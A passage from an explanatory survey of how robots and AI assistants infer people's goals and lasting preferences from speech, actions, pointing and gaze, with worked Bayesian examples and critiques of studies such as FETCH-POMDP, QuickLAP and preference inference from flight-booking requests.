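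With questions, the robot's last incorrect guess reportedly came 6% to 7% of the way through the session. Every later guess would then have been right, so top-1 accuracy should be at least 93%, not the reported 75% or 79%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two measures count guesses differently. The number of mistakes doesn't depend on either measure, so it is the safer basis for comparison.

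When the robot received the list of all 30 dishes, BALI's mistakes fell to 1.92 without questions and 1.64 with them. The actions-only baseline, which in this condition also knew many ways of cooking each dish, made 2.12, so words added little once the goals were known. With the same knowledge of cooking sequences and a classifier trained on 300,000 of them, BALI made almost no mistakes without questions and none with them.

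The simulated person's words were also simple. Two labels such as "warm" and "savory" narrow down a menu, but they are not commands like "pass me that one", whose meaning depends on what the speaker is doing.

The physical trials were a demonstration rather than a test. Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project cooked with a robot arm, using mock ingredients and appliances without heat or blades. They said their actions aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise them on camera, which meant that its evidence from actions also came as words. One person asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie. The robot guessed a fruit dish but started blending before it had fetched everything. Another asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. She said "the bowl", and it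 helped with a salad, though she marked one step, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute.

### Other ways to settle uncertainty

BALI's designers set its interruption cost by hand. A robot can also learn when to ask. In *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a household robot works with the same simulated person over several days and decides before each action whether to ask about her general intention, about the specific task, or not at all. The researchers trained this decision by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each question. They judge the result by a measure called clarification utility:

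U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This measure counts each question as one extra step of work. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If it asks on one step in four, it must be right 75% of the time to score the same. If it asked on every step, it would need an impossible 120% accuracy. In the reported experiments, PACT improved both accuracy and clarification utility over robots that never asked. The measure makes systems easy to compare, but it counts a question asked during a phone call the same as one asked at a quiet moment.

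Language models don't seem to ask many questions unless prompted. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave four models planning problems in which the assistant knew the plan the principal expected it to follow but only some of her goals. None asked a question, though this is weak evidence about their habits because the prompt told them to name the goals. The strongest model found 75% of the hidden goals in its best domain and 44% in a block-stacking one. Prompting the models to ask questions helped considerably in some domains, but another language model that knew the true goals answered them. A person with a vague idea of what she wants would give less informative answers.

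A robot can also learn a person's goal without speaking. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers the person towards a "critical decision point", where people with different goals would act differently. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, so a robot that speeds up the mixing will soon see whether the person reaches for a pan or a muffin tin. The method uses Bayes' rule in full, calculating the likelihood of each action from a stored collection of ways to reach each goal. It identified goals earlier and more accurately than the baselines in a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek. But it uses only actions, and it requires the fixed list of goals that BALI was designed to avoid.

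### Building with a hidden goal

The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* keeps more of the Bayesian calculation than BALI does. For the likelihood, a language model rates how well the person's actions match those predicted for each side view she might have of the structure. Separate code rejects any placement that would overlap another piece or leave a piece unsupported, so a bad prediction can't produce an impossible move.

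A speech recogniser and a language model turn what the person says into a structured suggestion, such as placing a certain piece in a certain cell. The robot can accept, change or refuse the suggestion, and may revise its plan as a result. The formal model also treats her messages as evidence about her goal, alongside her moves. In the implementation, however, the rating comes from comparing predicted actions with observed ones, so her words can affect it mainly through the history that the language model uses to make its predictions. The researchers wanted to examine how conversation changed the robot's beliefs, but their reported results don't separate the effects of words and actions. The robot can ask for clarification, but its uncertainty about the goal doesn't yet trigger a question.

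The test also reduced the enormous space of possible views to four, three that the participants might receive and one decoy. The robot's inference therefore used a fixed list after all. Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot:

| | Average steps | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| With goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Same system without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
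| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 |

The average trust score beforehand was 68.6. All five people finished the task with both language-model versions, but four gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot in frustration, so its 10.2 steps are not a completion time. The inference ran only twice per task. The probability of the true view started at 25% and rose on average each time. With five people, a difference of 1.2 steps is suggestive at best.

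The researchers also ran ten simulated sessions for each pairing of robots, each limited to 15 steps. Two reinforcement-learning robots finished every time, in five steps, while two language-model robots finished six times out of ten. A mixed pair never finished. The reinforcement-learning robots had trained only with each other and could not coordinate with a partner that behaved differently.

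## Robots that combine speech with pointing and gaze

A person who says "hand me that one" across a kitchen table usually wants one particular object, and a robot can help without knowing what she is cooking. The hidden goal is just the object she means or, if she wants something put down, the place. Bayes' rule still combines the evidence, but the likelihoods are much easier to calculate than in CLIPS, which needs a plan for every possible goal before it can work out how probable a single step is. For a pointing gesture, a robot needs only the direction of the arm and the position of each object, so it can repeat the calculation many times a second while she is still talking.

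### Multiplying words, angles and looks

The posterior for each object x is a product of four factors:

P(x | words, pointing, gaze) ∝ P(x) × P(words | x) × exp(−θₓ² / 2σ²) × P(gaze | x)

The first factor is the prior, and the second is the likelihood of the principal's words. The third is a Gaussian, or bell curve, in θₓ, the angle between the direction she points and the direction of the object. It leaves out a constant that is the same for every object and so cancels. The typical pointing error, σ, includes error in both her aim and the camera's measurement of her arm. The last factor is the likelihood of her pattern of looking.

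Suppose there are two mugs on the table, and the speaker is equally likely at first to mean either one. The line of her arm passes 1° from the first mug and 5° from the second, and the pointing error has a standard deviation of 5°. The Gaussian factor is exp(−1/50), or 0.98, for the first mug and exp(−25/50), or 0.61, for the second, so the gesture makes the first mug about 1.6 times as likely as the second. She also says "the blue one", which she is five times as likely to say if she means the first mug, because the second is closer to green. Together, the words and the gesture make the first mug about 8 times as likely as the second.

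| Probability of the first mug | Pointing error 5° | Pointing error 10° |
|---|---|---|
| From pointing alone | 62% | 53% |
| From words alone | 83% | 83% |
| From both | 89% | 85% |

Doubling the pointing error has little effect here because the robot's inference depends mostly on the words. If she had said only "that one", which fits both mugs equally well, the robot would have had to rely on the first row.

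The robot can use gaze in the same way. Suppose an eye tracker records her looking at the second mug, and such a look is three times as probable if she wants that mug as if she wants the first. The odds for the first mug fall from 8:1 to 2.7:1, and its probability falls from 89% to 73%. The threefold figure is hard to estimate because people look at things for many reasons besides wanting them.

As with words and steps in the grid, the multiplication assumes that the sources are independent given the intended object. This is only roughly true, because real speakers often put less effort into their words when they are pointing.

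### From a fixed rule to learned scores

The first well-known system of this kind did not use probabilities. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where a user wearing a magnetic position sensor on one wrist sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen. The user could create, move and delete coloured shapes by talking and pointing, as in "Put that there." The speech recogniser accepted up to five words per sentence from a vocabulary of 120.

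The program in *Put-that-there* read the position of the pointing cursor when the user said "that" or "there". The user could therefore pause before the word, and earlier hand movements didn't matter. The cursor also showed the pointing position the system had detected, so users corrected their aim before speaking. A robot looking at mugs on a table usually can't give this feedback. Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be completely accurate, and their system could ask the user aloud about ambiguous input.

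In *Learning from Unscripted Deictic Gesture and Language for Human-Robot Interactions* (2014), Matuszek, Bo and colleagues wanted a robot that could handle whatever people did naturally. Thirteen people each pointed out objects in 28 scenes as if to a robot, with no instructions about which words or gestures to use. Some circled a group of objects with a finger, and others swept an open hand over them. Their hands often passed close to objects they didn't want, so a classifier that used only how close the hand came to each object performed poorly. When its threshold was low enough to find 90% of the objects people had gestured at, only 34% of the objects it selected were correct, compared with 65% for a classifier trained on the whole movement.

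Their system adds the score for words to the score for gesture instead of multiplying them. Participants indicated several objects at once and might describe one and point to another, so a lack of pointing was no evidence against an object. Suppose one object scores 0.9 for gesture and 0.2 for words, while another scores 0.5 for both. The first ranks higher if the scores are added (1.1 to 1.0), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (0.25 to 0.18).

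On videos held back from training, combining language and gesture worked better than using either alone. The combination labelled every object correctly in 58% of scenes, compared with 87% for individual human judges who had both the video and the words. When five new people used the system to tell a robot which objects to put away, the gain disappeared. The combination found 90% of the right objects, up from 75% with gesture alone, but 21% of its picks were wrong, up from 5%. Adding the two scores makes such errors likely because a high score from either source can be enough for the system to pick an object. Speech recognition failures caused 46% of the language errors. The largest cause of gesture errors was people gesturing too far back, outside the area the robot was watching.

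### Updating the belief while the principal speaks

That system analysed each recording as a whole. Whitney, Eldon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Multimodal Referring Expressions in Real Time*, used a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for every object and revises it whenever new observations arrive. Each revision has two steps:

predicted(x) = Σ P(x | x′) × belief(x′)

belief(x) ∝ P(words, arms | x) × predicted(x)

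The first step allows for the chance that the principal has moved on from some object x′ to x since the last update. The second multiplies in the new evidence, as in the mug example. Suppose there are 14 updates a second, with a 1% chance of moving on at each. If the principal falls silent and lowers her arm, the first mug's probability fades from 89% to about 79% after one second. Without this fading, evidence from an old request could outweigh evidence from a new one.

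Whitney and colleagues set the chance that the speaker moves on to another object at 0.05% per update, and report that confidence falls by about 10% a second when there is no new evidence. These figures are inconsistent, because at their reported rate of 14 updates a second, confidence would fall by less than 1% a second. They set σ for pointing to one radian, or about 57°, because this kept the probabilities steady while an arm was swinging into place. With so wide a Gaussian, a single reading of the arm would favour the first mug by only 1.004 to 1.

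A wide Gaussian also crudely corrects for double counting. An arm held still for one second produces 14 readings of a single gesture, which the filter treats as independent evidence. With σ at 5°, combining them would give odds of more than 800 to 1 for the first mug, even though the principal pointed only once and not very precisely.

The filter ignores an arm that points far from every object, so it doesn't treat scratching one's nose as a request. It separately multiplies in the likelihood of each word the recogniser reports, without using grammar. The vocabulary for the four objects had 16 words, including "bull", because the recogniser often returned "bull" when people said "bowl".

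In the first test, 13 people stood in front of four objects placed about a foot apart. A laser dot showed which object to ask for, and they asked however they liked. There was no robot to respond.

| | Right object leading, share of the time | Right object leading at the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Words only | 32% | 46% |
| Pointing only | 73% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 91% |

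Pointing contributed most to the inference, partly because many people said only "hand me that" and partly because the speech recogniser lagged behind the camera. The benefit of combining pointing with speech varied a lot from person to person. For one participant, accuracy was 45.5% with pointing alone, 42.2% with words alone and 85.7% with both.

The second test used Baxter, a two-armed robot, which handed over an object once the probability that the person wanted it passed 70%. In 40 trials, the first object it handed over was correct 80% of the time. In 65% of trials it needed only one request, and in those it started to move an average of 1.2 seconds after the request ended. Most failures to respond happened because the sensors missed quick gestures and words. Most wrong handovers happened because the camera software placed the person's skeleton slightly above her body, so the line of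 her arm led to the object behind the one she wanted.

Whitney and colleagues also based the prior on how often one ingredient follows another in 42,212 recipes, which set the chance of moving from one object to the next in a simulated kitchen with 70 ingredients. When people typed ambiguous requests without a gesture, taking the previous ingredient into account raised the filter's accuracy from 48% to 53%. With a simulated gesture that narrowed the choice to three items, accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. One person asked for "the soy sauce it is next to the garlic", which a filter without grammar treats as a mention of both. Garlic is the more common ingredient, but the previous request was for coconut milk, and soy sauce follows coconut milk more often than garlic does. The gains are modest, and the simulated gesture always included the right item, whereas real pointing sometimes misses it.

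The filter makes little use of the relative timing of words and actions. Any time spent pointing at an object raises its probability, whether or not the principal is talking about it. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, cite research on sandwich-making in which 87% of reaches came with a look at the target, and people generally look before they reach. Speakers also tend to look at a thing shortly before they name it, so a glance at a mug just before the word "mug" is better evidence than one several seconds later. *Exploring Temporal Dependencies in Multimodal Referring Expressions with Mixed Reality* (2019) proposed building this into a Bayes filter over speech, head movements and pointing, on the hypothesis that timing would help filter out movements unrelated to the request. Bolt's rule is the extreme case, since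 his program used the hand's position only at the moment of the spoken word.

### Asking "this one?"

Baxter could only hand over an object or keep waiting. In 2017, *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, by Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, described a robot that could also point at an object and ask "this one?" Their model, FETCH-POMDP, treats the choice of action as a planning problem in which the person's goal is hidden. Handing over the right object earns a reward of 10, while the penalties are 12.5 for the wrong object, 6 for a question and 1 for a moment's wait.

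With two mugs and a truthful answer, asking first is worth 10 − 6 = 4 whichever mug the principal wants. If the more likely mug has probability p, handing it over immediately is worth 10p − 12.5(1 − p), which is more than 4 only when p is above about 73%. After "the blue one", p is 89% and handing over the mug is worth 7.5, so the robot should do that. After a vague "that one", p is 62% and handing it over is worth only about 1.4, so the robot should ask. The full model also considers waiting for more evidence. Unlike BALI's entropy rule, it takes into account how bad a mistake would be.

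The model then treats the answer as evidence like any other. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 if the robot has pointed at the right object and 0.01 if it hasn't. If the principal asks for a marker when there are two, and says "no" when the robot points at the first, the model assigns almost all the probability to the second without any special rule.

Sixteen people each made 54 requests to a Baxter robot with two bowls, two markers and two spoons on a table. The objects in each pair were identical, so words alone could not identify which one a person wanted. Half the participants stood 3.2 metres away with the objects 15 centimetres apart, so neighbouring objects were only about 3° apart from where they stood. The rest stood 1.22 metres away with the objects 45 centimetres apart, or about 20°. The researchers set the pointing error to 0.15 radians, or 8.6°. If a participant points straight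 at an object, a single pointing reading favours it over its neighbour by about 1.05 to 1 in the first layout and 16 to 1 in the second.

FETCH-POMDP's advantage depended on the layout. In the crowded layout, it was 11.1 percentage points more accurate than a robot that never asked, and 1.05 seconds faster than one that always asked at least once. In the spread-out layout, every version was more than 97% accurate and the gain was in time, with FETCH-POMDP 3.28 seconds faster than the robot that always asked. The researchers report a p-value of about 10⁻²² for this difference. With eight participants, the researchers' test can produce so small a value only if every trial counts as a separate observation, so the p-value overstates the certainty. A difference of three seconds is still plausible, because one robot always asks and the other rarely needs to.

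In the crowded layout, the robot that always asked questions was slightly less accurate than FETCH-POMDP, though the difference was not statistically significant. Whitney and colleagues saw a likely cause during the trials. The speech software repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question added another chance of error.

Many people used phrases such as "the spoon to the left of the bowl", and six of the sixteen believed afterwards that the robot understood such phrases. It didn't, but its questions usually led to the right object anyway. This made the interaction smoother but risked encouraging people to rely on words that the robot would never use as evidence.

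Looking ahead takes more computation as the number of objects grows. FETCH-POMDP can hand over each object, ask about it, or wait, so six objects give 13 actions and 169 pairs of actions to consider when it looks two steps ahead. The 70 ingredients of the simulated kitchen would give 141 actions and 19,881 pairs. *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) describes a robot that first asks about attributes such as colour or location, which can rule out many objects at once, and then points. The robot was 92.69% accurate and asked 1.71 questions on average, better than FETCH-POMDP on both measures.

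### Gaze that nobody meant as a signal

Aronson and Admoni tested gaze in a setting without speech. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot infers which object she is steering towards and adds its own movement to hers. The robot interprets the joystick input using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

Joystick movements have a convenient property. When two goals call for the same movement, the robot doesn't need to know which is the true one. When they call for different movements, the principal's own movement usually shows which she wants. Aronson and Admoni proved a version of this for two goals. Once mistakes are costly enough, the expected loss from having to infer the goal is at most

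R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (|A| − 1))

Here |A| is the number of possible actions, and R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest losses a wrong robot action can cause. With five actions and a loss of 4 for every mistake, the limit is about 0.27. With a loss of 8, it falls to about 0.01, because the principal is much less likely to make the wrong move herself.

The proof assumes that the user can make any move, but a joystick often controls only one or two directions of a robot hand at a time. She may therefore push forward first, which is right for both objects, when the best movement would be forward and to the left. A robot that already knew her goal could add the leftward part, and it may be able to infer that goal from her gaze before it could from her joystick movements.

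Twelve people at home steered a real robot in a laboratory over a video link to pick up one of two cups. Software divided their eye movements into fixations, the periods when the eyes rest on one thing, and labelled each as being on a cup, a part of the robot or an on-screen indicator. A hidden Markov model, which scores a sequence by assuming that a series of unseen stages produced it, gave each cup a probability. In one condition, the robot multiplied this probability by the one from the joystick.

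The joystick evidence built up smoothly, while the gaze evidence jumped from no information to near certainty when the person first looked at a cup. In 21 of the 47 trials with both sources, the jump came within the first 20 seconds. Those trials were shorter than trials with the joystick alone and needed less steering. However, people chose when to look, so some of these trials may have been faster because the person was more decisive. Averaged over all 47 trials, adding gaze made no difference.

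Gaze alone did worse than the joystick. In 35% of 95 trials, the person never looked at the cup they were reaching for. Some already knew from earlier trials where it was, and others probably saw it in their peripheral vision. Stray glances did more harm than missing ones, because they sent the robot towards the wrong cup. The person then had to steer away while watching the gripper and the wrong cup to avoid a collision, and the model counted those glances as further evidence for the wrong cup. One participant compared this to holding "a slimy eel", and some people gave up and changed their goal to match the robot's prediction.

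The robot's movement caused the look, but the model attributed the look to the goal. An assistant makes a similar mistake when it treats its own waiting as evidence that the principal needs no help. As Aronson and Admoni point out, gaze can't show whether a person is looking at a cup because she wants it or because it is in the way. A model could distinguish these two reasons only if it represented what the robot was doing at the time.

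The live result also shows that a prediction score is a poor guide to usefulness. *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation* (Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni, 2021) had found that gaze predicted goals better than the joystick did. Other researchers had analysed recordings and found that adding gaze to the robot's motion did not improve prediction. Neither analysis could show what happens when the robot acts on a wrong prediction and the person reacts.

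One solution is to make gaze a deliberate command. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) distinguishes implicit gaze, from which a system tries to infer intent, from explicit gaze, which a person uses to select an object. A virtual-reality study, *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), added a confirmation step. Users looked at a target and confirmed it, and the robot arm then grasped and placed the object. They finished faster and reported a lower workload than with a joystick, but placement was less precise. Confirmation removes most of the uncertainty about stray glances, but users have to learn to point with their eyes.

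### Leaving the combination to a neural network

In recent systems based on vision-language models, which take both images and text, a network receives the words, the picture and some representation of the gesture, and learns in training how much weight to give each. These systems rarely multiply separate likelihoods. Researchers still tend to supply at least part of the gesture's geometry themselves.

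*GIVE* (2026) starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions directly into robot movements. According to the paper, a raw image of a hand isn't enough because when the hand is far from the table and the objects are close together, pointing at one looks almost the same as pointing at its neighbour. *GIVE* therefore detects the index finger and draws a ray from it across the image towards the target. This needs no change to the pretrained model's vocabulary and no extra network to match gestures to words. A second pathway describes the person's broader intention.

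*VistaRef* (2026) builds the pointing ray into the network, which estimates the positions of the root and tip of the hand, follows the line between them and combines the result with the rest of the scene. The paper calls the ray a prior, but the ray only indicates where to look and does not give a probability for each object. *Pointing-Based Object Recognition* (2026) describes a more modular system that works from a single colour image. Separate programs find the objects, estimate the pointing direction and reconstruct depth, and a captioning model describes the selected objects to help when the geometry is unclear.

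*GVT3D* (Shah, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) converts words, gesture and a three-dimensional scan of the scene into one shared numerical representation. To save computation, it processes only a coarse region around the estimated pointing direction, so it cannot find a target outside that region, however clear the description. If the sideways pointing error were 5°, for example, a region reaching 10° to either side would miss about one target in twenty.

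A network should handle a phrase like "the spoon to the left of the bowl" far better than the word-by-word filters of 2016 and 2017. But the explicit formula has an adjustable pointing error, which a designer can raise from 5° to 10° if they know that the principal has stepped back. A network has no such setting, so it has to learn from its training examples that pointing is less reliable from farther away. A network that outputs an object or a movement also doesn't necessarily supply the reliable probabilities that a robot needs to decide whether to ask a question. *LEGS-POMDP* (2026) keeps the older POMDP framework and uses language and gesture to guide a search for an object. The two approaches could also be combined, with a language model scoring the words for each object, as in CLIPS, and a Gaussian scoring the gesture.

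Smart glasses would suit such systems because their camera captures roughly what the wearer sees. *Beyond Language* (2026) identifies what a person means from words and hand pointing in first-person images. Gaze will be harder to add. Aronson and Admoni's participants watched the robot through a fixed camera, so the researchers did not have to track head movements or work out gaze in three dimensions, but the gaze signal was still too unreliable to use alone.

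## Learning lasting preferences from language and recorded behaviour

Most of the systems described so far infer what a principal wants at the moment, such as a particular mug or the yellow gem in a puzzle. Knowing that goal doesn't help with the next task, but a lasting preference carries over to situations the principal has never mentioned. A person who wants her coffee carried well clear of her laptop, for example, will want the same tomorrow with a different cup on a different table.

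Researchers usually write preferences as a reward function:

R(path) = θ₁ × f₁(path) + θ₂ × f₂(path) + …

Each f is a feature, a measurable property of the path such as its length or its distance from the laptop. Each weight θ sets how much the principal cares about that feature and whether she wants more or less of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out the weights from someone's behaviour, often by applying the Boltzmann formula to whole paths instead of single steps.

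### One demonstration, many explanations

Suppose a person guides a robot's arm to show it how to bring her a cup. The path swings wide of a laptop and passes close to her chair. She may want the cup kept away from all electronics, or only from this laptop. She may want it near her, or she may like curved paths. Each explanation makes the path about equally likely, so the demonstration can't show which is right. More demonstrations help only if she rearranges the objects enough that the explanations predict different paths, and few people have the patience for that.

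Now she says "keep it away from electronics". With invented likelihoods and equal priors, Bayes' rule gives:

| What she cares about | Likelihood of the path | Likelihood of the sentence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from electronics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Distance from this laptop only | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Closeness to herself | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Curved paths | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1% |

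If a phone is lying on the table the next day, the robot should keep the cup away from that too. It can learn how far away from her demonstration, but not from her sentence. Suppose the shortest path would have passed 10 centimetres from the laptop, and her path was 20 centimetres longer but passed 40 centimetres away. She accepted 20 centimetres of extra travel for 30 centimetres of extra clearance, so a metre of clearance is worth at least two-thirds of a metre of travel to her, unless she was being careless.

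*Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (2018) had already combined language and behaviour, using videos of demonstrations synchronised with descriptions in ordinary language. A learner that watches silent demonstrations needs many of them to discover that distractors, coincidences and speed don't matter, and narration reduced the data required. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained a neural network to turn a command into a reward function. The learned rewards transferred to new tasks in realistic visual environments, while a network that mapped commands directly to movements performed poorly. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, trained the reward function and the behaviour together. They also generated extra goals and relabelled recorded paths with them, so that the system would cope better with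 unfamiliar goals.

### Using words to choose the features

These systems mostly assumed clear commands. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who demonstrates a path for a coffee mug and says only "Stay away". Her words don't specify what to avoid, and the path alone has several explanations, but together they are often enough to infer that she means a laptop.

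The method uses language models twice before any reward learning starts. GPT-5 receives the sentence, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and proposes what the sentence meant. The shortest path serves the same purpose as the gap in the wall in Baker and colleagues' mazes, because it gives a route she didn't take to compare with the one she did. If her path bends away from the table, the model should propose "Stay away from the table", and if several readings fit, it returns them all. GPT-4o then produces the mask, which marks each of the 19 numbers describing the scene as relevant or irrelevant to the clarified sentence.

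A neural network learns the reward from the demonstrations, with an added penalty for paying attention to irrelevant numbers:

penalty = Σ |r(scene with number j disturbed) − r(scene)|

The sum covers the numbers that the mask marks as irrelevant. Suppose the sentence is about the laptop, and disturbing the person's recorded position changes the network's score for a scene from 5.0 to 4.2. That adds 0.8 to the penalty, so training pushes the network to ignore where she is sitting. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but the network could then never learn about the laptop if GPT-4o wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant. In the experiments, deletion did poorly with masks from the language model.

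Hwang and colleagues tested the method with simulated people who could want, avoid or ignore each of five features. It generalised well from only five demonstrations per preference, while Fu and colleagues' approach needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match it. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the paths it chose and the best available paths was 45% smaller than with the earlier approach.

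The language models were the weakest part of the system. In a test with only six preferences, GPT-5 recovered the intended meaning of ambiguous commands 76.4% of the time. Real speech should be harder, because each test command concerned a single feature and left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). Even for clear commands, about a fifth of the numbers that GPT-4o marked as relevant were irrelevant. The system also learns one reward function instead of a posterior over many, so the robot can't use its uncertainty to decide when to ask for clarification.

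*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses corrections made while the robot works, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model edits the robot's list of features in response. The model can add the laptop, broaden "laptop" to "electronics", and drop a feature that no longer matters, such as distance from a bowl. Demonstrations then set the features' weights. The researchers write out Bayes' rule for the feature list, P(list | correction) ∝ P(correction | list), with a uniform prior, but they don't calculate the posterior, and the language model returns a single list instead.

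Broadening matters because an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the correction called for a new feature but 0.59 when it called for a broader one, on a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. Still, generalising from "laptop" to "electronics" is a guess. If the person worries about this laptop because she has borrowed it, the robot will take pointless detours around calculators. In the example with the cup, the laptop-only explanation kept a probability of 9%, which later evidence could raise. FLEX replaces the narrow feature with the broad one and does not keep the narrow one as an alternative.

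### Calculating a posterior over the weights

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calculates a posterior quickly enough to update it while a person is driving. A driver who shares control of a simulated car nudges the steering wheel near a construction zone and may also speak. The nudge alone could mean that she wants to avoid the cones, change lanes or keep close to a puddle. Like CLIPS, *QuickLAP* multiplies the likelihood of the action, the likelihood of the words and a prior, but the hidden quantity is a set of weights.

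A language model doesn't score the sentence in this system. It converts the sentence into three things for each feature: whether the sentence concerns it, how far its weight should move, and how confident the model is in that shift. Abi Nader and colleagues treat the suggested shift as a noisy measurement of the true one, with less noise when confidence is higher. A feature that the sentence doesn't concern gets a narrow prior, which holds its weight almost still. Every term is Gaussian or close to it, so a short formula gives the most probable change in each weight:

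change = (d + μ/σ²) / (1/s² + 1/σ²)

Here d is how much the nudge changed the feature, μ is the shift the language model predicts, σ² is the variance of the noise in that prediction, and s² is the variance of the prior. Suppose the nudge takes the car one unit further from both the cones and a puddle. With s² = 1 and no words, the weights on both features increase by 1. If the driver adds "Stay far from the cones!", the model might predict a shift of 2 for the cones with σ² = 0.5, and their weight increases by (1 + 4)/(1 + 2), or 1.67. The prior for the puddle narrows to, say, s² = 0.01, so its weight increases by only 0.01, and the robot attributes the nudge to the cones.

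Abi Nader and colleagues report errors in the learned weights more than 70% lower than with corrections alone or with simpler ways of combining the two. Participants in their user studies also preferred the resulting behaviour. One weakness is that the language model is given the effect of the nudge when it interprets the sentence, so its suggested shift may already reflect the nudge. The formula would then count the nudge twice.

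### What a flight request reveals

A request can reveal lasting preferences even when the speaker only wants one thing done. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." If that flight is also the most expensive, she may like JetBlue or expensive flights in general. But she called it the JetBlue flight and not the expensive one, which suggests that the airline mattered more.

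Their model assumes that a speaker has two reasons for choosing her words u, given her preferences θ:

P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is the probability that she would use these words to get the best flight on offer. P_reward is the probability that she would use them to describe her general tastes, regardless of which flights are available. The researchers call α her nearsightedness, since a high value means she cares mainly about the present choice. Bayes' rule turns P(u | θ) into a posterior over preferences, which becomes the prior for her next request.

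In this invented example, α is 0.5, the three possible preferences are equally likely at first, and the JetBlue flight is the dearest of three:

| She likes | P_action | P_reward | Average | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 65% |
| Expensive flights | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.155 | 34% |
| Cheap flights | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1% |

With P_action alone, a preference for JetBlue and a preference for expensive flights would be equally likely, at 50% each. If the JetBlue flight is the cheapest next time and she asks for it in the same words, the probability that she likes the airline rises to 98%.

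In this model, the "action" is the flight that the customer's words refer to. The assistant has to infer which flight that is, because it never observes her doing anything. Lin and colleagues trained a separate model to make this inference, and it picked the best flight for the customer 74% of the time.

The researchers paired online workers for a booking game, one as the customer and the other as the assistant. The customer received eight secret weights, between −1 and 1, for features such as airline and price. In the first round, the customer described the best of three flights. In each later round, with three new flights, the assistant could book one or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20. By these figures, guessing beats asking only if the assistant is more than 64% sure, so customers had good reason to give information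 that would help in later rounds. The researchers collected 2,568 requests over 813 games. Some identified a single flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others listed nearly everything the customer liked and disliked.

The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. After each request, the model estimated the weights and used them to choose a flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three that the customer had never discussed.

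| | Chose the customer's best flight |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Only the flight that the words refer to (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of tastes (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Knowing three of the eight weights exactly | 60.2% |

Treating the words as a description provided most of the information, and adding the flight they referred to gained only 1.3 points. That gain generally grew as requests accumulated. Customers kept mentioning the same strong likes and dislikes, while each new flight they asked for was evidence about all eight weights. Two versions that inferred preferences directly from words, without calculating how probable the words were under each preference, reached only about 53%.

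A model that knew which of the two readings to trust for each request would have reached 62.9%. Part of the remaining difficulty is therefore deciding whether "the cheap JetBlue flight" expresses a liking for JetBlue or merely identifies a flight. The customers also had to act out preferences set by random numbers. Real travellers mostly prefer cheap flights, and an assistant that started with a prior favouring them would need less evidence.

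*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a similar flight task, in which the assistant learns from the user's choices. The paper evaluates language models against an assistant that calculates an explicit posterior over the user's weights for departure time, duration, stops and price.

### Software that watches the screen

Someone who types "help me with this section" to a chatbot leaves out as much as someone who says "pass me that one". *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a writer who has been revising part of a paper. A standard chatbot can only ask which section he means. The paper's system uses a record of his screen to find that he is working on the section about applications, has recently read an essay on calm computing, and has an adviser who suggested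 looking at interface agents. It then drafts a paragraph using this context.

The software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that reads images transcribes what changed. A language model then writes propositions about the user, such as "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", each with a confidence score. The software searches for related old propositions, which the language model rewrites. When the user also sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the software merged two propositions with a confidence of 6 out of 10 into the proposition that he is regularly distracted by such recipes, with a confidence of 10.

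Shaikh and colleagues say one can loosely interpret this as a Bayesian update. But the software doesn't calculate how probable the message would be if he were not easily distracted, and the confidence is just a number the language model outputs when prompted for one. The researchers preferred this number to the model's internal probabilities, which tend to be overconfident.

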